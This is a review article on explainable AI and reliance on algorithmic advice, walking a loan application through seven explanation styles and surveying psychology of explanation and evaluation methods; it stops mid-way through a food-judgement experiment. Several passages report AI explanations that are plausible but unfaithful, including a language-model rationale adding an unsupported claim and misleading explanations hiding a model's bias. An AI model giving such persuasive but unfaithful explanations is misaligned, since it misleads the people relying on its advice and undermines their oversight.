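# Explanation styles that fit human reasoning and their effect on reliance on algorithmic advice

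## Algorithmic advice, explanation and reliance

Algorithmic advice is a recommendation or prediction that a computer system gives to a person, who then makes the final decision. For example, a bank's software may estimate that an applicant is unlikely to repay a loan, and a loan officer then decides whether to lend. Many such systems also give reasons, which may take the form of a list of weighted factors, a rule, a few similar past cases or a paragraph of prose. Researchers call this form the explanation style and study it in the field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI).

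Psychologists and computer scientists have asked which explanation styles resemble the way people reason, and whether this resemblance leads to better decisions. It does not necessarily do so, because an explanation that readers immediately understand may help them notice that the advice is wrong, but it may also make the advice more convincing whether it is right or wrong.

### Where people receive algorithmic advice

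Experiments often use lending, partly because public records of past applications provide both cases and known outcomes. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked participants to accept or reject loan requests from a public dataset, and counted a decision as right when it matched the outcome in the data. In real lending, an explanation can be for the loan officer, who receives advice, or the applicant, who receives a decision. The law mostly concerns the applicant. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, cite the European Union's data protection regulation, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions, and the United States' Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal. Several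 explanation styles were designed for applicants, who want to know what to change, before researchers tried them on decision-makers such as loan officers, who have to judge whether the advice is sound.

In medicine, the people who receive algorithmic advice are usually experts with their own views. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer unaided but misses it after accepting incorrect advice.

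People who ask a chatbot a question, by contrast, often do so because they do not know the answer. The language model produces both the answer and the reasons for it, and *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) notes that its errors can be subtle as well as obvious. Some questions also have no correct answer against which to judge the advice, a point that *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes about personal and moral advice. Most experiments avoid this problem by using tasks with a recorded answer, so their findings apply most directly to questions of fact and prediction.

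### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people use technology such as autopilots and industrial controllers, defines trust as the attitude that a person or a machine will help one reach one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's advice. In Lee and See's account, trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still looks like the best option. A client may also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation.

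The distinction between trust and reliance matters because researchers have measured both under the name "trust". Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, compare two experiments meant to measure trust. One team counted how often participants followed the machine's prediction, and the other gave participants a questionnaire. The two methods can produce different results. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more trust in an AI system did follow its recommendations more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = .425), so differences in stated trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. An explanation that raises trust on a questionnaire may therefore change few decisions.

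More reliance is also not always better. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. If a system is right nine times in ten, a loan officer who accepts its every recommendation will do well on average. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, classify this as mere compliance, since she has not distinguished good advice from bad. She also has not clearly relied on the advice if she would have made the same decision without it. Many experiments therefore record a decision both before and after the advice, and the formulas for reliance use both.

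How much a person can improve on accepting all of a system's advice depends on the kind of errors the system makes. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if the errors are random, there is no pattern to detect, and the best policy is to follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the system. Systematic errors can be corrected by someone who knows about them. For example, a credit model might regularly overestimate the risk of people who have just moved to a better-paid job, and a loan officer who knows this can adjust for it. Explanations have a chance of improving decisions when the system makes systematic errors and the reader knows enough to recognise them.

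### One loan application in seven styles

Suppose Nora Lind asks a bank for $18,000 over 60 months to buy a van. She earns $42,000 a year and pays $900 a month on existing debts. She has held her job for eight months, has $3,000 in savings and has not missed a payment in six years. The bank's system estimates a 31% risk that she will default. The bank has set the system to advise rejection whenever the risk exceeds 20%, so it advises the loan officer to reject her application.

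An estimate of 31% implies that about seven in ten such applicants would repay. Rejecting these applicants can be sound policy for the bank even if Lind would have repaid. Experiments generally score advice against the recorded answer for each case, which is a stricter test than a lender would apply to its own policy.

**Feature weights** list the inputs and how much each one pushed the advice up or down:

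| Input | Effect on estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Starting point: average for all applicants | 15% |
| Existing debt payments of $900 a month | +9 points |
| Eight months in current job | +6 points |
| Term of 60 months | +5 points |
| Amount of $18,000 | +3 points |
| Income of $42,000 | 0 points |
| Savings of $3,000 | −1 point |
| No missed payment in six years | −6 points |
| Estimate for this application | 31% |

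A widely used method called SHAP produces weights of this kind. For each input, it averages the change that the input makes to the prediction over all combinations of the other inputs. The weights add up to the gap between the average prediction and the prediction for this case. Cau and Spano showed the weights to participants as coloured bars. The table gives a quick overview, but the weights do not show what an applicant most needs to know, which is what would have to be different to obtain credit. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) makes this objection using real credit denials from a lending platform.

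A **rule** states conditions that are enough, almost always, to produce the advice:

> If existing debt payments exceed $800 a month, time in the current job is under 12 months and the term is over 48 months, the system advises rejection. This holds for 96% of the applications that meet these conditions, which make up 5% of all applications.

The two percentages are the rule's precision and coverage. The rule omits Lind's clean repayment record because a clean record hardly ever changes the advice for applications that meet the three conditions. The rule does not apply to the other 95% of applications.

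With **similar past cases**, the system searches its records for the applications closest to the present one:

> Applicant A borrowed $17,000 over 60 months, paid $950 a month on other debts and had been in her job for six months. She defaulted. Applicant B borrowed $20,000 over 60 months, paid $850 a month and had been in his job for ten months. He defaulted. Applicant C borrowed $18,000 over 48 months, paid $880 a month and had been in her job for 14 months. She repaid in full.

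The loan officer has to draw the conclusion herself, and she may decide that Lind looks more like C than like A. Designs differ in what they show about the earlier cases. Cau and Spano showed the system's predictions for those cases, which illustrate how the model behaves. In a car insurance example, Binns and colleagues described what later happened to a similar customer, which is evidence about real outcomes.

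A **counterfactual explanation** states a change in the inputs that would have changed the advice:

> If Ms Lind's existing debt payments had been $400 a month instead of $900, the system would have advised approval.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this style for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a lender refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant with £45,000. Usually several such statements are true, and someone has to choose among them. Lind might also have been approved with a longer time in her job and a shorter term. Readers may infer too much from the statement they see, for instance that payments of $350 would also have led to approval. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns that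 such inferences can be wrong when the model is complex.

A **contrastive explanation** answers the question "why this option rather than that one?" The alternative in the question is the foil. The loan officer may have no doubt that the full loan is risky, and may wonder instead why the system does not advise approval on other terms, say $10,000 over 36 months:

> The smaller, shorter loan would lower the estimated risk to 23%, still above the 20% limit. The remaining obstacles are the $900 a month in existing debt payments and the short time in the current job.

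The answer leaves out the amount and the term because the foil already changes them. A different foil would need a different answer. Some systems supply the foil themselves. For example, the tool in *Reason to explain* (2023) gives a rejected credit applicant the rule behind the rejection, then a rule that leads to approval. The difference between the two rules is the explanation.

**Evidence for and against** covers each option that the loan officer might choose:

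| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Approve as requested | No missed payment in six years; some savings | Debt payments already take 26% of income before tax; eight months in job; five-year term |
| Approve $10,000 over 36 months | Same repayment record; estimated risk falls to 23% | Risk still above the limit; the sum may not pay for the van |
| Reject | Estimated risk of 31% on the terms requested | The bank turns away an applicant with a clean record |

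In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that this style should replace recommendations. He thinks a contrastive explanation still serves to persuade, because it offers only evidence for the machine's choice and against the others. Under his proposal, the system need not recommend anything, so the loan officer would no longer see the word "reject" on her screen. She would have no recommendation to overrely on, although the selection of evidence could still steer her. The table also takes more work to use than a single recommendation, as *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges in a clinical setting.

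A **written rationale** is an argument in ordinary language, today usually the product of a language model:

> The bank should decline this application. Ms Lind already spends about a quarter of her pre-tax income on other debts, and this loan would add to that burden for five years. She started her present job only eight months ago, so her income may not be secure. Her excellent repayment record counts in her favour, but it does not make up for the strain a new $18,000 loan would put on her budget.

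Lenders have a practical reason to want such text. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) observes that neither loan officers nor applicants read a column of weights, so developers pass the weights to a language model and ask for prose. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), a Claude model turned the weights behind one credit denial into a short letter that reproduced their values, directions and order without error. The rationale for Lind is accurate in that sense too, but the language model added the idea that her income "may not be secure". The credit model found only that a short time in a job is associated with default. Remarks like the one about her income make the paragraph read like a person's argument. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the advice and plausible if it convinces a reader, and a rationale can be much more plausible than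 faithful.

The seven explanations accompany the same estimate for the same applicant, but they differ in content as well as form. Only the similar cases include other borrowers, and the rule leaves out Lind's best argument. So when an experiment finds that one style led to better decisions than another, the cause may be the information it contains rather than its resemblance to human reasoning. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, mention an earlier team that declined to compare two styles directly because it was unsure whether they contained equivalent information.

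### Explanation as a means of oversight

The hope that explanations would improve decisions arose because modern models are opaque. A lender can see why a simple scoring formula produced a decision, but not why a large ensemble of decision trees did. These ensembles now lead credit benchmarks, and lenders do not want to give up their accuracy. A loan officer who makes the final decision but sees only the word "reject" has little basis for disagreeing, which limits human review as a safeguard. Miller recalls that users of early decision support systems often ignored recommendations they did not trust, or followed them blindly. Many researchers thought that giving users reasons would help with both problems.

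The Lind case shows how this could work. Suppose the weights had shown that six years without a missed payment raised the applicant's estimated risk. The loan officer would recognise this as absurd and could set the advice aside. If instead the advice was right and the officer had overlooked the existing debts, the explanation would direct her to a figure she could check, giving her a good reason to change her mind. Schemmer and colleagues describe both mechanisms and a third that works against them, in which people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and accept wrong advice more readily.

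Experiments have given mixed results. Schemmer and colleagues list five earlier studies that tested feature weights for individual cases. Appropriate reliance improved in two, worsened in two and did not change in one. A meta-analysis cited in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found no significant difference in decision performance between people who received AI advice with explanations and those who received it without. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that they helped participants tell correct advice from incorrect. Such gains may not mean that people are better at spotting a system's mistakes, because when most of its advice is right, people who simply follow more of it will make more correct decisions.

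## How people explain, and what it means for an AI explanation to fit

Much of the case for making AI explanations resemble human ones comes from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), which reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller did the review because he thought developers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He focused on everyday explanations, which concern a particular event or decision, and drew four main conclusions. People explain an event by contrasting it with something that did not happen. They select one or two causes out of many, find causes more satisfying than statistics, and adapt the explanation to the listener.

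### Contrast

Someone who asks "why did Elizabeth open the door?" may want to know why she did not leave it closed, why she did not open the window instead, or why Michael did not open it. In Miller's example, "because she was hot" is a good answer to the first question, but it does not explain why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, since the heat was a reason to do either.

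In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton worked out which causes can answer a contrastive question, such as why P happened rather than Q. According to his difference condition, a good answer names something that helped to cause P and that has no counterpart in the events that led to Q not happening. In his example, Smith contracts paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. If only Smith had untreated syphilis, his infection explains why he rather than Jones has paresis. If both men had syphilis, the infection is still a cause of Smith's paresis but no longer explains the contrast.

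The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a looser test, in which an explanation cites a cause of the actual event that would not have been a cause of the alternative. He explained why he went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 by citing Monash's invitation, which could not have caused a trip to Oxford. Lipton objects that the invitation would pass this test even if Oxford had also invited Lewis, in which case it would not explain his choice.

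The difference condition can change which facts about Nora Lind's application matter. Suppose the bank's system advised approval for another applicant who also paid $900 a month on existing debts, but who had held his job for ten years and wanted a 36-month loan. The loan officer asks why the system treated the two differently. Lind's debts come first in her feature weights because they raised her estimated risk more than any other input, but the other applicant had the same debts. The different advice is explained by her short time in the job and her longer loan term.

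Lipton doesn't say how to choose among several differences, as we would have to here. He also concedes that his condition works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. Without a second case, we have to ask what would have been different earlier if the outcome had been different, which rarely has a definite answer. The same problem affects counterfactual explanations, several of which are true of Lind's rejection.

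Experiments suggest that people explain by contrast. In one that Miller reports, some participants described robots and others explained why the robots belonged to a certain category. The descriptions mentioned more features, while the explanations focused on the features that set one category apart from another. Some philosophers doubt that every why-question contains a hidden alternative. According to Miller, Van Bouwel and Weber hold that people who ask out of curiosity may want the whole chain of causes, and that people ask contrastive questions mainly when something has surprised them. A loan officer who receives unexpected advice is in the second situation, but one who wants to learn how the system generally works may not be.

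### Selection and conversation

Even after a contrast has narrowed the question, many causes usually remain. *A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) discusses a train that would not have crashed if it had been going slower, had carried a lighter load or had run on a track without a bent rail. People call the bent rail "the" cause because trains normally travel at that speed and with that load without crashing. Similarly, Cheng and Novick (1991) observe that accident investigators do not attribute a plane crash to gravity. But Cheng and Novick tested their own model against accounts based on normality and conversation, so psychologists agree more about which causes people select than about why.

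The selection also depends on who is asking. Lipton borrows an example in which an Indian peasant attributes a famine to drought, while a World Health Organization official attributes it to the government's failure to store enough food. Both are right about the causes, but the peasant is comparing this year with other years and the official is comparing India with other countries.

Miller concludes that a statistical generalisation does not satisfy people as an explanation unless they are also told what causes it. If the loan officer reads that applicants with new jobs default more often, she will want to know why. The written rationale for Lind gave a cause, Lind's insecure income, that the credit model had not supplied.

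Explanations are also part of a conversation. Hilton applies four rules that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for cooperative speech: a remark should be true, informative, relevant and clear. "The estimated risk is above 20%" may be informative to Lind, but the loan officer, who already knows the bank's limit, learns little from this statement.

Hilton's experiments showed that people judge the truth of an explanation separately from its relevance. Participants were told that a watch broke when a hammer hit it. When they learned that this happened during a routine factory test, they rated "the hammer hit it" as a less informative, less relevant and worse explanation, but they believed it as much as before. A fault in the glass had become the more natural explanation to give. In another case, by contrast, new information reduced belief. A worker blamed his lung cancer on his factory, and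 participants became less convinced that the factory was the cause when they learned that he smoked heavily and that lung cancer ran in his family.

Making an explanation more informative can make it less likely to be true. Hilton followed the *New York Times* reports on the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which gradually replaced a vague explanation involving the booster rocket with more precise ones. Each refinement made the explanation more useful but also gave it more ways to be wrong. The same applies to an AI explanation that names one specific cause.

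### Arriving at an explanation

The reader of an explanation also reasons about it, and philosophers distinguish three forms of inference that she might use.

**Deduction** derives a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. The bank's system advises rejection whenever the estimated risk exceeds 20%, and Lind's estimate is 31%, so the system advises rejection.

**Induction** generalises from observed cases. Past applicants with new jobs defaulted more often than others, so future applicants with new jobs probably will too.

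**Abduction** is reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. The loan officer is surprised that the system advises against lending to Lind, who has a clean repayment record. Large debts elsewhere would explain the advice, so the officer has reason to suspect that she has them.

The last example follows a pattern from Charles Peirce, whom Miller credits with first treating abduction as a separate form of inference. With this pattern, people can only suspect that a hypothesis is true, because another one, such as a data entry error, might explain the advice equally well. Later writers therefore added a step in which people compare hypotheses and infer the one that best explains the facts. People who reason this way need a standard for judging which explanation is best, and they do not always use probability.

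Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, tested whether people prefer explanations with fewer causes. Students read about an alien with two symptoms. One disease caused both symptoms, and two other diseases caused one symptom each. When students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. This choice may have been sensible, since having one disease is usually more likely than having two.

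Lombrozo therefore told another 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease, using different numbers for eight groups of 18. In the most extreme group, 50 aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases occurred independently, an alien was about ten times as likely to have both common diseases as to have the rare one. More than a third of the group still chose the rare disease. Across all groups, students took the frequencies into account, but they started with a bias equivalent to believing the simple explanation was about four times as likely as the complex one. Poor arithmetic does not seem to explain the bias. In a separate problem, 69% correctly calculated a joint probability, and they were not significantly more likely than the others to choose the two diseases.

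In a third experiment, 108 students watched slides that showed which aliens had tested positive, and later estimated how common each disease was. Committing to a simple but unlikely explanation led them to overestimate how common the disease in that explanation was. In Lombrozo's fourth experiment, people could overcome the preference for simple explanations when the probabilities unambiguously favoured the complex one.

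The preference for simple explanations also varies with the problem. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found it strongest when participants compared one cause with two causes for two independent effects, as in the alien cases. It was weaker when two causes jointly produced a single effect, and it reversed under another causal structure. Researchers disagree about which causes to count when measuring simplicity. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* distinguishes the total number of causes in an explanation from the number that are themselves unexplained. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) suggest that people may think a single disease is more probable because they assume diseases are rare. That assumption is reasonable in medicine but a poor guide to a credit model that combines dozens of inputs for every applicant.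 An explanation that gives one cause for such a model's advice may satisfy the reader but misdescribe the model.

People also overestimate how well they understand how things work. In the first study of Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil's *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), 16 graduate students rated their understanding of devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks on a seven-point scale. Their ratings fell after they wrote step-by-step explanations of several of the devices, because writing exposed gaps they had not noticed. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it much stronger for knowledge of how things work than for facts, procedures or stories. A loan officer who has read a clear explanation may likewise feel that she understands the system until she has to predict its advice for the next applicant.

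### Three senses of fit

An AI explanation can resemble human reasoning in its form, its concepts or its criteria. It fits in form if it has the features of everyday explanation, such as a contrast and a small number of causes. It fits in concepts if it uses ideas the reader already reasons with. It fits in criteria if it relies on the considerations a particular reader would use and gives them roughly the weight she would.

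These can come apart. Suppose the officer handling Lind's application judges people mainly by their repayment record, and the bank has a model that compresses hundreds of account records into a few statistical components. The system might then produce this explanation:

> The system advises rejection rather than approval because this applicant's value on component 4 is 1.9. It would have advised approval if the value had been below 1.2.

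The explanation that cites component 4 has the form of an everyday explanation, with one cause and a clear alternative, but the officer has no idea what component 4 is. The table of feature weights uses terms she works with every day, debts, income and savings, but she would never explain a rejection to a colleague by reciting seven numbers. The written rationale fits better in both form and vocabulary, but it treats the repayment record as a minor point in Lind's favour, which conflicts with the officer's own criteria. It would match the criteria of a colleague who looks first at debts.

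The conflict may be useful to her because it shows where she and the system disagree, which she can then investigate. A developer could hide the conflict by having the language model write mostly about the repayment record. Unless the credit model also changed, the rationale would then fit her criteria better but be less faithful to the credit model.

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, provide evidence about fit in concepts. They recruited 1,250 people in the United States and assigned each of them to one of 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Participants saw a feed of political posts in the order that their algorithm had chosen, with no description of how it worked. They practised with feedback and then predicted, without feedback, which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. The researchers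 expected people to succeed only if the algorithm met three criteria:

| Criterion | Meaning | An algorithm that failed only this criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The concept comes readily to mind | Ranks posts by their number of first-person pronouns |
| Compact | People can treat it as a single idea | Ranks by good or bad writing, depending on whether a post has more than the median number of likes |
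| Aligned | The algorithm applies the concept as the person would | Ranks by likes after adding random noise to the counts |

Participants predicted correctly 85% of the time when an algorithm met all three criteria and 54% of the time when it did not, where guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy was at least 79.6% for every algorithm that met all the criteria and at most 61.6% for every other algorithm. Technical complexity mattered much less. People could predict a deep learning model that ranked posts by severe toxicity, but they did poorly with a simple count of pronouns.

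Participants who did not find the right concept usually substituted a familiar one. Among those whose algorithm ignored likes, views and other signs of engagement, 44% believed it used them. Participants who described their algorithm exactly right predicted it with 97.5% accuracy, so the main difficulty was finding the concept rather than applying it. An explanation might therefore help just by naming the concept, but Popowski and colleagues gave participants no explanations, so they did not test this.

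The result does not carry over directly to advice. Popowski and colleagues point out that predicting what an algorithm will do differs from detecting its errors, which often requires knowing something about how it works inside. If a credit system is aligned with a loan officer, so that it applies the idea of a risky applicant just as she does, she can predict its advice by asking herself what she would decide. But this method fails whenever the system disagrees with her, and those are the cases in which its advice could change her decision.

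People often say that they want AI systems to reason as they do. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 150 people in the United States about three imaginary types of AI. The first could not accurately report how it reached its output. The second accurately reported reasoning that could feel foreign to people. The third accurately reported reasoning that its designers had modelled on that of a thoughtful, informed person. The researchers told participants to assume that all three were equally accurate. Of the participants, 86.6% said they could imagine at least one situation in which they would prefer the AI with human-like reasoning.

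That question made agreement easy, and the answers about particular uses were more divided. A statistically significant majority preferred human-like reasoning in 5 of 16 domains, including moral dilemmas, bail and military targeting. Participants were least likely to prefer any one type for predicting the weather or scheduling meetings. The wording may also have influenced them, since "thoughtful" and "informed" sound more favorable than "foreign". More importantly, the survey measured preference, not performance. Participants did not use any of the systems, and the assumption of equal accuracy ruled out the possibility that human-like reasoning might lead to worse advice, or worse decisions by the people who receive it.

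### From fit to better decisions

The hope that explanations which fit will improve decisions depends on an argument with four premises:

1. Everyday explanations have identifiable features.
2. People understand AI explanations better when they have those features.
3. Readers who understand an explanation can better tell right advice from wrong.
4. They act on this, so their decisions improve.

There is good evidence that everyday explanations have identifiable features, although psychologists dispute some of the details. Miller infers from research on how people explain things to each other that AI explanations with these features are easier to understand, but Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether familiar reasoning has this effect. Understanding an explanation helps a reader recognise wrong advice only if she knows something that conflicts with it. An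 officer may understand that the system counted $900 a month in debts against Lind and still have no way of knowing that Lind paid off the largest of them last week. An officer who does notice a weak reason may follow the advice anyway, for example because she thinks the system has better data.

The rival hypothesis is that fit makes people more willing to accept advice whether it is right or wrong. Lombrozo's students accepted simple explanations that were less likely given the numbers, and Rozenblit and Keil's students overestimated how much they understood. Readers of a short, clear explanation from an AI system could make both mistakes and see no need to check further. Developers may also have an incentive to encourage this. Miller notes that if the purpose of an explanation is to generate trust, persuading the person could take priority over giving the true cause.

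Better decisions would not show which hypothesis is correct. Suppose a system gives right advice on 80 of 100 loan applications. Officers who see no explanation accept 60 of the 80 right recommendations and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so they decide correctly in 70 cases if rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right decision. Explanations that help them tell right from wrong advice might lead them to accept 70 right recommendations and only 5 wrong ones, for 85 correct decisions. Explanations that merely persuade might raise acceptance of both kinds by a fifth, to 72 right and 12 wrong, for 80 correct decisions. Decisions improve in both cases, but the officers accept less wrong advice only in the first.

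## Measuring whether an explanation is good

Researchers can ask readers whether an explanation is clear, test whether readers can predict what the system will do, compare the explanation with how the system actually works, or record readers' decisions. Only the last method directly measures whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice, but the other measures are easier to collect, and many papers use only those.

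Most papers on explanation methods do not seem to test them with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned evaluation by people in their titles or abstracts, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) reported such an evaluation. The true share is probably higher, because the search covered phrases such as "user evaluation" but not "user study". Suh and colleagues mention an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had tested with users, but they point out that even a tenfold error in their own search would raise the share only to 7%. The tests they found were often weak. Thirteen papers did not give the number of participants, and many just asked people whether the method was explainable.

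### Ratings of satisfaction and understanding

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, wrote a questionnaire that researchers still use, for instance in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026). It measures satisfaction, which they define as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Users rate their agreement with eight statements on a five-point scale. Four of them, adapted to the bank's system, are:

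- From the explanation, I understand how the system works.
- This explanation of how the system works has sufficient detail.
- This explanation shows me how accurate the system is.
- This explanation lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the system.

The last statement describes the ability a loan officer most needs, but her agreement with it shows only that she believes she has that ability. Rozenblit and Keil's students similarly believed they understood how zippers work until they had to explain it.

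The original evidence for the questionnaire was thin. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each statement was essential or useful for measuring satisfaction, and dropped one statement that many found confusing. Eight volunteers then rated good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. They rated the good ones higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The bad explanations also contained irrelevant details and some errors, which made this an easy test.

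More recent validation studies have also focused on the questionnaires themselves. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, translated the System Causability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire about explanation quality, and dropped one item after checking the content. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) has separate items for whether people understand a model's input and whether they see why it would matter to the prediction. The two sets of ratings were related but distinct, with correlations of .53 for numerical inputs and .66 for categorical ones. A scale like this could show that a loan officer doesn't know what "component 4" means, but not whether she makes better decisions once she does.

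Other questionnaires fail to separate the qualities they are supposed to measure. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) had 166 people compare two ways of explaining why a system had classified a product review as fake. One highlighted words in the review, and the other was a short text from a language model that followed the reasoning ten people had described in interviews about how they judge reviews. Participants preferred the text on all six qualities they rated. But ratings of satisfaction and understandability correlated at about .99, and those of trust and decision support at about .96. Only mental effort was clearly distinct from the other qualities. Participants seem to have formed one overall opinion and repeated it under several headings (a halo effect), so a high rating for decision support doesn't show that anyone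 would catch more fake reviews. Naveed and colleagues had also instructed the language model to write a "convincing, trustworthy explanation", which may partly account for the ratings.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether ratings can distinguish a useful explanation from an empty one. They asked 189 Americans to choose the age at which imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. During practice, everyone saw the best age after each answer. A third also received an explanation with a usable reason, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another third received an empty explanation, for example that claiming at 70 gives the most benefits in the long run. The rest received no explanation.

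In a later test without help, participants who had received useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years after empty explanations and 2.87 after none. Only the advantage over empty explanations was statistically significant, but the group with useful explanations earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than either of the others. Participants were equally satisfied with the system whether its explanations were useful or empty.

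Participants who said the explanations had helped them did tend to make smaller errors (r = −.32). Shymanski and colleagues think this is because people who do well feel better about the explanations, whatever their quality. The test also measured how well people had learned a task, and participants had no advice to accept or reject.

### Simulation tests

In a simulation test, the reader predicts the system's output for a new case or for an altered version of a case she has seen, and researchers check the prediction. For example, the loan officer might read the explanation of Nora Lind's rejection and then predict the advice for the same application with a 36-month term.

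The officer might predict correctly without the explanation, so researchers need a comparison. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a test in two phases. The predictor sees the original case, the system's answer and an altered case, and predicts the system's answer to the altered case. She then predicts again with the explanation added, and researchers credit the improvement to the explanation. The explanation must not already give the answer to the altered case. According to Lind's counterfactual explanation, debt payments of $400 a month would have led to approval, so a question about payments of $400 would only test whether the officer had read the explanation.

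Tests with people are expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models as the predictors. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses them to estimate how useful explanations would be to people, citing earlier work in which such estimates correlated with actual usefulness. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, show how such a test can go wrong. They chose cases so that the system being explained was right in half of them. A predictor that always gave the correct answer would therefore match the system only 50% of the time. Language models that saw only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers matched the system more than 70% of the time on several datasets, which means they made many of the same mistakes without any information about the system. Explanations added little except where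 the task was hard.

Making the predictor choose between labels such as "Class 0" and "Class 1", instead of the names of the answers, created another problem. The highest-scoring explanation revealed only which label stood for which answer, for example that Class 0 meant "surgeon", and nothing about how the system worked.

The result also depends on who makes the prediction. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained language models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five other models that made the predictions. Because the explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, they helped the weaker predictors and hurt the stronger ones. Similarly, an explanation could help a human novice but mislead an expert.

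### Faithfulness and plausibility

Ratings and predictions do not establish that an explanation describes what produced the advice. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge this, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. When people rate an explanation, they rate how plausible it is.

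Researchers therefore test faithfulness on the model, for example by removing the inputs that the explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. Lind's feature weights attribute six points of risk to her eight months in her job. If the bank's developers replaced the eight months with a typical length of employment and her estimated risk hardly changed, they would have reason to doubt the weights. But this method assumes that each input contributes independently. A short time in a job might raise the risk only for applicants with large debts, in which case no single number would describe its effect. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to fail some test of this kind, because an explanation simplifies the model. They recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which cases, instead of whether it is faithful.

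Their example of a plausible explanation that may be unfaithful is a text generator trained on explanations that people have written. It learns what people usually say about such decisions, but its text need not reflect the model's own process. The reasoning traces of language models may be unfaithful too. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid the bias than when truthful ones revealed it.

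An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, showed some participants the exact formula a model used to estimate apartment prices. The formula subtracted money for each additional room because the model had already counted bedrooms and bathrooms separately, but a reader could easily take this correction for a mistake.

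Even an explanation that improves decisions may be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to reject answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting never showed what the system had based its answers on.

### Predictions, preferences and decisions about food

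Buçinca and colleagues compared ratings, a simulation test and real decisions using the same explanations. For each of 24 photographs of meals, participants judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, gave two kinds of explanation. Inductive explanations showed four similar plates, from which participants could draw their own conclusion. Deductive explanations listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, which participants could combine with general knowledge about fatty foods. Everyone in the main comparisons saw both kinds, each for half of the meals.

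In the first experiment, 183 people did what Buçinca and colleagues call a proxy task, a simulation test that stands in for real decisions. They knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people made the decision themselves. Of these, 65 received advice with explanations, 19 advice alone and 18 no advice.

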